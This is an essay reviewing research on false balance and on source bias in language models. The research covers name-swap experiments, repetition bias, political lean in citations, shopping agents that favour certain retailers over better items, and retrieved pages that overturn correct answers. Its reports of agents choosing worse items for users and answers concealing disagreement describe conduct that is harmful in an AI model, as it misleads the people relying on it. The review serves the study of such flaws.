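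These effects are modest, but Koehler presented the count prominently. In an ordinary article, it might be half a sentence between two vivid quotations.

### Why the count does not fully undo the effect

Koehler suggests several explanations. One is that people are bad at allowing for how someone selected the evidence. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even though they knew he was unusually cruel. Two opposing comments may also lead readers to sort the experts into two camps, which moves the readers' estimates towards the middle. Or seeing a disagreement may make people less sure of everything. The comments may also cancel out and dilute the useful information in the table. Koehler thinks this less likely, because two typical, non-conflicting excerpts did not blur the differences between the films in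 the same way. That evidence is weak, though, because the results for typical excerpts fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, which describes a disagreement along with where most experts or most of the evidence stand. Sharon Dunwoody, who championed the idea, asked reporters to share more than one point of view but also to say which has convinced most experts. Other experiments show that this works rather well, and their findings are compatible with Koehler's results, which might seem to show that it fails.

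Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, divided 714 Americans into five groups and asked them what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%.

| What the group read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| A falsely balanced article | 63.5% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
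| The 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the figure and the explanation, then the article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered the estimate by about five points, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Stating the figure first raised the estimate far above its level with no article at all, but people who had just read "97%" still gave an average of 86%. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the figure without the article, so their experiment cannot show how much of the remaining gap false balance caused. Koehler's experiment isolates the effect of false balance because both of his groups had the count. Together, the experiments suggest that stating the count brings readers' estimates much closer to the truth and that adding opposing quotes reverses part of that improvement.

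Stating the weight of evidence also helps when it comes after the competing views. In *When Fairness is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change and found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement. The estimates fell even when a mainstream view appeared alongside, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. Rapp said of this reminder in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, "They take that up and they use it."

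It matters how the article or programme conveys the weight of evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which German students (101, 390 and 396) saw a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three scientific advocates and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. The researchers measured students' attitudes to the vaccine and willingness to have it, before and after the debate. Outnumbering the denier made no reliable difference, even in the third experiment, where everyone on the panel spoke. Failure to notice the imbalance doesn't explain this result, since about four in five students could recall exactly how many advocates had taken part.

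Two other measures did help. In the second and third experiments, some students read a short explanation of false balance before the debate, and the denier then did less damage to their intention to vaccinate (partial eta squared of .037 and .018) and to their confidence in the vaccine (.027 and .022). The explanation protected general attitudes in only one of the two experiments. A rebuttal, in which an advocate answered the denier's claims, usually had a much larger effect, up to .154. So a reader seems to gain most from learning why the majority rejects the dissenting argument. The effects may be smaller elsewhere, because all the participants were students and none could have held a firm opinion about a disease that doesn't exist.

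Prior opinions probably limit the effects of both false balance and its remedies. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* reports survey experiments from around the 2020 American election in which falsely balanced stories had little or no effect on beliefs about voter fraud. In the Cook experiment, the article lowered estimates of scientific agreement but did not significantly change people's own views on climate or policy. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, puts the effect of a consensus message at 0.55 standard deviations on what people think scientists believe, but only 0.12 on what they believe themselves. The safest conclusion is that false balance misinforms readers about expert opinion, whether or not it changes their minds about the subject.

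### Ninety experts against ten

Suppose 100 qualified researchers have studied whether a policy reduces emissions, and 90 say it does and 10 say it doesn't. A search agent writes a 600-word answer without mentioning these numbers, and a reader guesses the split from the space each side gets.

| Answer | Words for the 90 | Words for the 10 | Majority share the reader would guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
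| Equal space | 300 | 300 | 50% | 40 points too low |
| Space in proportion | 540 | 60 | 90% | None |
| Minority omitted | 600 | 0 | 100% | 10 points too high |

The equal answer gives each dissenter 30 words and each member of the majority about three. It correctly shows that a dispute exists and leaves room to explain the minority's reasoning, but it badly misrepresents the state of the field. A fair sample would also rarely be split evenly. If the agent picked two of the 100 researchers at random, it would get one from each side only about 18% of the time.

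Proportional space represents the split accurately, but few readers measure it, and the failure of the five-to-one panel is a reason to doubt that proportion alone will persuade them. Koehler suggested testing whether quoting experts in proportion to their numbers would correct readers' estimates, a different outcome from the one Schmid and colleagues measured. Sixty words may also be too few because, as Boykoff and Boykoff note, an unfamiliar idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one, so strict proportion can make a serious minority argument look silly.

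Leaving out the minority produces a much smaller numerical error than giving it equal space. The reader loses little if the ten are repeating a refuted claim. But the ten may have noticed that the policy fails in poorer countries, and then the omission hides the most useful finding in the literature. Either way, the reader can't tell that anything is missing. An agent could leave out the minority by accident, because ten papers by different researchers drawn at random from the 100 would include none from the minority about a third of the time.

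A better answer would give each view as much space as it takes to explain, regardless of how many people hold it. It would state that 90 of the 100 hold one view, explain the evidence that persuaded them, give the strongest minority argument, and say how the majority responds. Koehler's results suggest that some readers would still underestimate the agreement, but they would have the information to correct that mistake.

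### Disputes without a count

The example works because it began with the number 90, but real disputes rarely come with a reliable count, and people who want to make a field look divided can supply a misleading one. More than 31,000 people with science degrees have signed the Oregon Petition, which rejects the claim that humans are disrupting the climate. According to Cook and colleagues, signing required only a bachelor's degree, over 99% of the signatories had no expertise in climate science, and the total is about 0.3% of Americans who have earned science degrees since 1970. An agent that reported "31,000 scientists disagree" could cite a source for the number but would misrepresent what climate scientists think.

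Even a good count of experts measures their opinion, which can lag behind the evidence or rest on a few shared datasets. People who allege false balance, editors who promise to give views "due weight", and researchers who score the balance of a model's answers therefore need a defensible estimate of where the evidence lies, with reasons for whose views they counted. Where no survey or review exists, a model can describe the range of findings and say that nobody has measured how many experts accept each one.

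No estimate can settle a dispute over values, such as whether higher pay for most workers justifies some lost jobs. A poll could show how many people hold each view, but the minority would not be making a factual error, and a model that gave both positions equal space would not misrepresent any evidence. False balance could arise only in how the model treats the factual claims each side makes.

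## Experiments that change only the name of the source

To test whether a source's name affects a language model, researchers give the model the same text twice, change only the name attached to it, and see whether the model treats the text differently. Researchers who study newsrooms can count how often reporters quote officials, but they can't rerun a story with a restaurant owner saying the same words, so they can't tell whether a reporter quoted an official because of the official's title or argument. In experiments with language models, changing only the name has changed which claim a model accepts, which article it recommends and which page it cites.

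### How a name swap works

The researcher gives a model two texts of equal quality, attributes them to different sources and asks the model to choose one. The researcher then swaps or removes the names and asks again. Many models tend to pick the first text or the last, so the researcher presents each pair in both orders. If the texts are equal, any remaining bias must come from the names, so it measures the model's source preference. This term describes a pattern in the model's choices and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

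Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measure the tilt with questions about a fact on which two tables disagree:

preference = P(A, with sources shown) − P(A, with sources hidden)

P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer in table A, scaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. Schuster and colleagues take it from the model's output probabilities rather than from a written answer.

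In one experiment, two tables about an invented woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when the tables have no source names. When the researcher attributes that date to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other to a social media user, the probability rises to 75%, so the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability might rise from 45% to 61%, a preference of 16 points, and the average is then 18 points. Subtracting the probability without source names removes any preference the model already had for one date or one table position.

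### Government agencies first, individuals last

Schuster and colleagues ran this test on 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings, events and products, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They also invented the sources, which included newspapers such as the *Hearthview District Daily Sun*, government agencies, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. An invented newspaper has no political leaning or record of errors, so the test measures how models react to the type of source.

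All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. This ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the answer labels or drew less attention to the sources.

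The agencies in the experiment suited the questions, so this result isn't clear evidence of elite sourcing. A civil registry keeps records of births, so a careful person would also believe it over a stranger on social media. The result doesn't show that a model would believe a labour ministry over an economist about how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose.

All the models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and social media users with many followers. When the researchers labelled the newspapers' circulation figures as article IDs, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just favouring larger numbers. Academic titles, age, gender and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects.

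The models rarely declined to choose. In one version they could answer "Can't be answered", which is the sensible response when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Eight of the 13 gave that option an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it a probability above 50%. Larger models generally did better. For most models, adding the names of sources made little difference to how often they declined.

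Unlike the models in these experiments, a deployed assistant can reason before it answers, and it can report that the registry gives one date and a social media user gives another. The results show which source a model favors when it has to choose, but they don't measure how often it would leave the disagreement out of its answer.

### One account, two copies

In a second set of tests, Schuster and colleagues pitted a government agency against social media users and gave the users extra support in three ways.

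| Support for the users' answer | Which answer the models favoured | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | The users' | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the table printed twice | The users' | 30.0 points |
| Two users, both named on a single copy | The agency's | 6.2 points |

Printing one user's table twice reversed the ranking, but naming a second user on the same copy did not. By these figures, an extra copy made a difference of about 30 points and an extra name about five. The models were responding to how much text supported a claim and hardly at all to how many sources did. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which they tend to rate a statement as more accurate when they have seen it before.

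A short calculation shows how far this is from sound reasoning. Suppose that one of the two dates is right, that each is equally likely at the start, and that registries are right 90% of the time and social media users 60%. If a registry and a user disagree, the chance that the registry is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

A second copy of the same user's post leaves this at 86%, because it adds no information. A second user who checked the date independently lowers it to 80%. If users were more reliable, two of them could rightly outweigh the registry, but repeated posts from one user should still count only once, however reliable that user is.

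Search agents often encounter repeated text, for example when ten websites carry the same press agency story. The experiment used exact copies, though, and websites usually change a few words, so ordinary republication could have a smaller effect. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a named source, which suggests that naming sources reduces this effect somewhat.

Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the repetition bias but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was an exception.

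The second remedy was further training. The researchers trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the unchanged original gave when it appeared once. The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising particular kinds of source.

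The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, made the model much less sensitive to repetition. Repeating a table with no source moved the model 45.9 points away from a government agency's answer before the training and 9.6 points after it, a fall of 79%. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the agency over a table without a source. When the model chose between agencies and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

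This is good evidence that developers can train repetition bias out of a model, but the setting was easy. Schuster and colleagues point out that a program that deleted duplicate tables would have solved the same problem. Such a program would work less well on the web, where copies differ slightly and two pages may agree because two reporters separately found the same thing.

### Real outlets and political leaning

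Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested how 12 models from six developers responded to real source names. In one experiment, the models acted as news editors and compared pairs of AI-written stories about the same event, attributed to American outlets with left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning reputations. They picked the story that better met journalistic standards. If the models had judged only the text, each outlet would have won about half its comparisons. The larger models' choices were furthest from this even split, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets.

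Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of American outlets and collects left, centre and right coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, and the researchers varied the information they gave it about the sources.

The models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centrist ones even when the outlets' names were hidden. Showing the names widened the gap for most of the larger models. When the researchers swapped only the names, the models' choices largely followed the names, so a right-leaning article was chosen much more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smallest models chose all three kinds about equally often, perhaps because they had learned less about the outlets.

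A model that picks one article for publication isn't doing quite the same job as one that answers a question and cites several pages. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, came closer to that job. They collected 1,340 pairs of short news passages from 2024, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, about the same event. Five models answered a question about each event and cited one or both passages. The researchers then calculated a Citation Preference Index:

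CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

A model that cited 55 left-leaning and 45 right-leaning passages would score 10%. All five models cited left-leaning passages more often, with scores from 5.0% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 10.6% for the larger. GPT-4o scored 9.2%. The imbalance is modest, probably in part because the models could cite both passages.

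Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the lean, and swapping them nearly reversed it. Dai and colleagues also ran six conventional search programs on the same passages. These programs, which rank pages mainly by how well the text fits the question, ranked the two sides almost equally, with scores between −2.8% and 1.6%. At least in this experiment, then, the lean arose when the model chose what to cite. A commercial search engine uses many other signals and might add its own lean.

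Other evidence from Dai and colleagues is harder to interpret. GPT-4o identified an article's political leaning 64% of the time from its text and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. The researchers conclude that models struggle to detect slant in text. But the study labeled each article with AllSides' rating of its whole outlet, so a model would be marked wrong for correctly finding no slant in a neutral hurricane report from a left-leaning newspaper.

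Neither experiment shows whether the models favour left-leaning outlets because of their politics. AllSides classes the Associated Press as left-leaning and Breitbart News as right-leaning, but a model might favour the Associated Press because of its reputation for accuracy. Separating the two explanations would require comparing outlets with similar records of accuracy but different politics, and neither group matched its outlets this way.

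An outlet's name can also change how a model classifies an article's political leaning. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify thousands of articles as left, centre or right, with and without the name of an outlet. Adding the name shifted the classification towards the outlet's known leaning, and in most of the model families they compared, the larger versions shifted more. Invented names that sounded political had a similar effect. On a disputed question, a model that tries to balance its sources by leaning may therefore rely mostly on the outlets' names and little on what the articles say.

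### Telling a model to ignore the name

Telling models to avoid bias did not reliably reduce it. Khan and colleagues told their models not to let preconceptions about news sources sway them, and to consider whether the article was well rounded and backed by evidence. This had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations in one version, and in another had the model first analyse the possible political bias of each passage. Both instructions strengthened the lean to the left in nearly all cases.

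Nobody has shown why this happens. A model told to avoid bias may become more cautious and turn to the outlets it associates with neutral reporting, which would be the ones it already favoured. The instruction may also make the model pay more attention to the names.

Instructions work better when they give the model something specific to look for. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models choose among sellers of the same product on Amazon. When told to consider price, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Park and Kim used a program to write and test many prompts, guided by a score for sensitivity to outlet names, and report that this substantially reduced the effect. They tested article classification, so the same prompts might not work for citations. Still, their result suggests that researchers should measure an instruction's effect before relying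 on it, even if it sounds sensible.

### Asking a model whom it trusts

Auditors cannot rely on a model's own account of which sources it considers credible. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, the model stated a clear preference for one source but behaved as if it favoured the other. For instance, two models rated older people as more credible when asked, but favoured younger people's information when resolving conflicts.

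Khan and colleagues found the same kind of gap with real outlets. They measured the standard deviation of the outlets' win rates, which is zero if the model chooses every outlet equally often. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it was 29 points when the model ranked outlets by name and 18 when it chose between articles. For Mistral Nemo, the figures were 29 and 10. An article contains information besides the outlet's name, so it makes sense that the name counts for less. Auditors therefore have to test the model on the task that its users will give it.

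### Agents that run their own searches

The experiments described so far gave the model two or three texts, but a search agent finds its own, and these differ in content, quality and position on the page. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested whether source preference persists under those conditions. They gave 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or scholarly papers. The agents wrote their own queries, received up to ten results from the live web and could select any number of them.

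A model could select a website more often simply because the site offers better items or ranks higher. To control for quality, Song and colleagues had another model check which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. They then compared results that met exactly the same requirements. To control for position, they moved every item in a list along one place on each run until each had appeared once in every position, so a list of nine results needed nine runs.

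Websites also faced different competitors, so the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which, much like chess ratings, raises a site's rating more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. They then converted each rating into a score, where +10 means the agent would select the site's items 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average site.

Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas. Of the 144 scores, one for each of the 12 agents on each of the 12 most common sites, 110 showed a clear preference. The median was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The agents mostly agreed. All 12 favoured Walmart, though only two favoured Target, a similar American retailer.

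These preferences could lead agents to choose worse items for users. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. The table shows the median share of cases in which the agent chose the worse item.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item selected |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
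| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

The agents made some mistakes anyway, as the 19% shows, but they passed over the better item about two times in three when it came from an avoided site.

The 68% may partly reflect how sites write their listings, since a site may be favoured for its clear descriptions. To separate this from the effect of names, Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and source names, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. Most of the change came from the address alone. Some preference remained when the names were hidden, so names explain only part of it.

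In a final check, researchers swapped the web addresses and source names of two equally suitable items. For shopping, a favoured site's label made agents 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same item, depending on the agent. The increase was 9 to 21 points for scholarly papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, although the hotel result wasn't statistically clear for three agents.

This is the best evidence that source preference operates during a real search, but little of it applies directly to news. A shopper's request lists requirements that an item either meets or doesn't. Articles about the minimum wage have no such list, so "one requirement fewer" has no clear equivalent there. The scholarly searches are the closest case, since a careful answer about wages and jobs would draw on papers. Even there, the agents saw only titles, addresses and short extracts and couldn't open a page.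 An agent that reads the whole paper might rely less on where it was published.

### Where the preference may come from

Song and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that training rewards a shortcut. They invented pairs of retailers with names such as Kelto-Varnis and Temnuki-Dalnuki, and trained three models on 5,000 choices between products. The training always rewarded the better product, and in one version the better product came from a particular retailer 80% of the time. Afterwards, when both retailers offered equally good products, the models chose that retailer's product 70% to 75% of the time. When the retailer had supplied the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose its product 25% to 29% of the time. The models learned to favour a name because it usually went with the right answer.

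The same method can remove a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over equally good rivals 54% to 63% of the time. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time.

Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) describe a similar shortcut in news in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*. They found that models trained only to predict the political bias of articles tended to recognise which outlet had written them. If most of an outlet's articles carry the same label, its usual wording is an easy clue to that label.

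Researchers don't yet know how general-purpose models come to favour particular news outlets. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't match the models' rankings. The models ranked CNN and the BBC high and Fox News low, even though Fox News appeared with the phrase more often. Later training affects these preferences, because two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different ones.

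The second explanation is that models use the retailer's name to guess information missing from the search result. Requests often specified a price that the search result didn't mention, and agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured retailer by saying that it usually has low prices. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, all five models they tested chose the favoured retailer less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address had no bearing on the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other retailer usually has low prices reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption with another, and the developer has to know in advance which site the model avoids.

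### When a name is good evidence

Much of this could be good judgement. A newspaper's name gives some indication of whether it checks its facts or corrects its errors, which a short extract doesn't show. In the calculation about the registry, a difference in reliability justified moving from 50% to 86% based on the labels alone. Dai and colleagues oppose removing the names of outlets because a model that couldn't see them might cite unreliable pages more often. Some preferences also vary sensibly with the topic. Khan and colleagues found that models chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision.

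The argument is convincing when the text doesn't settle the question, but much weaker when the model has the relevant evidence. The agents in Song and colleagues' study could often have seen from the results that one item met an extra requirement, and the models that chose among AllSides articles could read the articles. A reputation for good journalism is a reason to expect a good article, but it shouldn't count for much once the model can judge the article itself.

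Some of the preferences are also inconsistent. Khan and colleagues found that models drew different conclusions from an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or its age in years. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more when choosing between articles. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its own name, but in only 53% under its X account name. The models seem to tie reputation partly to the exact wording of a name, which helps anyone who sets up a lookalike news site.

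A general ranking of sources also doesn't help much with a particular question. Schuster and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, so an individual outranked an institution. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people it has treated badly may know things it doesn't report.

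None of these experiments included the most capable models of late 2026, and most used fairly small ones. The problem may not fade as models improve, because Khan, Dai, and Park and Kim all found stronger effects in larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in newer versions of Qwen and Llama. More capable models have learned more about sources' reputations, but they may not be better at judging when to disregard them. In a dispute over the minimum wage, for example, a model can reasonably open a central bank's paper first because of the bank's name, but it should weigh the paper by its data and methods.

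## Experiments on how retrieved pages change the conclusion

Source names affect which page a model picks. Researchers can also test whether the pages a model reads affect its conclusion. They keep the question fixed, change the pages, and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Relevance and credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page, they kept the passage that best matched the question. A model then read one passage for yes and one for no, and had to choose an answer. Several later studies reuse or criticise this experiment.

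A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that passage's answer. A passage paired with six opposing passages, once in each order, has 12 contests. If the model gives that passage's answer in nine of them, its win rate is 75%.

Wan and his co-authors then had another model edit the passages. Some edits added features people look for in a trustworthy page, such as scientific references, more information or a neutral tone. Compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!", these made no difference or lowered the win rate. Other edits made the passage look more relevant. One of these added a line at the top saying the text was about the question, which raised the win rate substantially even though it contained no evidence.

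Favouring relevant pages is reasonable up to a point, since a page that answers the question deserves more weight than one that mentions it in passing. The effect of the added line is the real problem, because a careful reader would ignore that line. The results for references and tone are harder to interpret, because rewriting a passage can unintentionally make it worse, and the models saw no web addresses or dates that might have helped them check a reference.

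The five models date from 2023, and later work partly revises these findings. *Whose Facts Win?* notes that the 2024 study did not test whether models are influenced by who provides the evidence, and its own experiments, which swapped source names, show that they are. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that ordinary retrieval systems treated all pages as equally valid, and that GPT-4o had no clear advantage over open models. The systems handled conflicts better when researchers added background on each outlet. Models may therefore use credibility when a label states it but miss it when they have to infer it from the writing.

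### Changing the mix of arguments

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) objected that the wording of the 2024 questions could itself have pushed models towards an answer. They took 107 debates from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s ProCon website and wrote six neutral versions of each question. The models read no arguments, arguments from one side only, three arguments from one side and one from the other, or equal numbers from both. They shuffled the order of the arguments and ran every version 15 times. Five models answered all the questions, and four others answered only the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

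The models usually moved in the direction of the arguments they read. When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It always favoured removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. It favoured removal 93.3% of the time after reading three arguments for and one against, but opposed it only 59.4% of the time after reading three against and one for.

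The number of arguments on each side didn't fully explain the models' answers. Llama 3.1 405B always took a position against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, when it read only arguments against the law. When the arguments included one in favour, the share of negative answers fell to 6.7%. Perhaps the model's answers already tended to favour the law, and one supporting argument was enough to bring them back to that position.

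In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the model's answers took the same side before it had read anything. Every model that answered the full set had some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't shift its answers.

Reading arguments also changed whether a model took a position. With no arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of runs. It never refused after reading arguments, even evenly balanced ones. If search products have a similar effect, turning on search would make a model more likely to give an opinion.

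These questions are matters of opinion, so a shift is neither an error nor an improvement. Triedman and Shmatikov emphasise the risk that whoever controls the sources can control the model's stance. The models in their experiments also had to pick a side, whereas an assistant can describe the disagreement.

### When an answer should report the disagreement

Whether an assistant should describe a disagreement depends on why the pages disagree. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions with about nine search results each. Two annotators independently labeled how each question's results related to one another and discussed any differences, then a third reviewed the labels. They used five categories, each calling for a different kind of answer.

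The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, gave the right kind of answer. The table counts outdated pages and misinformation together, and the annotators found only five cases of misinformation.

| Relation between the pages | What the answer should do | Without a hint | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | Answer plainly, without inventing doubt | 78.4% | 90.1% |
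| They answer different parts or senses of the question | Combine them, without staging a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| They report conflicting opinions or research findings | Set out the dispute neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Some are outdated or false | Give the current, correct answer | 74.2% | 80.3% |

The model did by far the worst on disputed questions. In a sample of failures the researchers examined, its answers to these questions gave only one viewpoint or leaned strongly towards one. Common accuracy checks would miss this. About 96% of the model's factual sentences had support in the search results, and it included the right answer about 91% of the time when a question had only one.

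A live system has to identify the category itself, and the best model did so correctly 65.3% of the time. When the researchers had Gemini guess the category before answering, its score on disputes rose to 73.3%, but its score on questions without a conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. Asking a model to look for disagreement may lead it to report some where none exists.

The benchmark also puts conflicting opinions and conflicting studies in the same category, and calls for a neutral summary of both. This suits a question about human nature. But if twenty good trials contradict one poor one, giving both sides equal weight is false balance, and the benchmark could give such a summary a high score.

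Training may help models more than prompting does with a related decision, whether to answer at all. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to assess each document and classify the conflict before answering. They scored how well the models refused when the documents couldn't support an answer, from 0 to 1. Untrained models scored at most 0.429, and trained ones at least 0.826.

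### Measuring the disagreement an answer hides

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure hidden disagreement claim by claim. A model splits an answer into small factual claims, compares each claim with every retrieved document, and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Older measures often pass a claim if any document supports it. ConflictScore also records the documents that contradict it, and produces two numbers:

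- Count = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims
- Ratio = the average, over all claims, of contradicting / (supporting + contradicting) documents

Suppose an answer about the minimum wage contains four claims.

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Share contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate rises cost few jobs | 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Restaurants cut staff hours | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
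| The latest rise took effect in January | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Studies disagree about teenagers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four claims are in conflict, so the count is 0.5, and the ratio is about 0.21. Lower scores are better. The last claim scores well because it states the disagreement. A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, so documents on both sides can support a claim that includes both a rule and its exceptions.

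Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contentious topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. About half of the claims in the reports had documents on both sides (51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B). Averaged across all claims, only 15% to 17% of the relevant documents disagreed with the claim. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that, for a typical conflicted claim, fewer than a third of the relevant documents disagreed. The models seem mostly to have stated what the majority of their documents stated and left out the rest.

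Telling the models to be balanced had little effect. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts lowered the count to 0.50 for Mini and 0.51 for Nano, but raised it to 0.56 for Qwen.

The figure of one half probably overstates how much disagreement the reports hid. If a report says that one study found large job losses and another found none, the program may split the sentence into two claims and mark each as contradicted, which would give a fair report a bad score. ConflictScore also gives every document the same weight, so an unreliable website can cause a well-established fact to be marked as in conflict.

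The scores were useful as feedback. In a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 89.0% after it saw which of its claims were in conflict and tried again. With a prompt that only told it to attend to the evidence, it answered 86.8% correctly. But the feedback sometimes made answers worse. In one case, the model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. On the second attempt, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages supported that answer.

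### How far to trust a page

If a page contradicts what the model learned in training, the model's answer can follow either one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with health questions that have known answers, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already rated web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The table gives the share of correct answers to 27 neutrally worded questions.

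| Model | No page | One helpful page | One harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |

GPT-4.1 could already answer most of the questions correctly, but a single harmful page overturned more than half of those answers. The models did much better when the input also contained helpful pages. The sample was small, at 27 questions, but the drop in accuracy is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

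It would be tempting to conclude that models should trust their training more. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that any fixed rule of this sort will fail somewhere, because the right decision depends on how often the pages are right in the setting where the model works. They express this with Bayes' rule:

odds that the page is right = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a page and a model disagree, and exactly one of them is right. In past disagreements of this kind, the page was right 80% of the time, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in the page's favor. Suppose also that the model gave the same answer every time someone asked it without the page. If the model is three times as likely to be this consistent when it is right as when it is wrong, its consistency multiplies the page's odds by 1/3.

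- Pages usually right: (0.8 / 0.2) × 1/3 = 4/3, so the page has a 57% chance of being right.
- Pages often wrong: (0.4 / 0.6) × 1/3 = 2/9, so the page has an 18% chance of being right.

The model should follow the page in one case and its memory in the other, even though the page, the question and the model's memory are the same in both.

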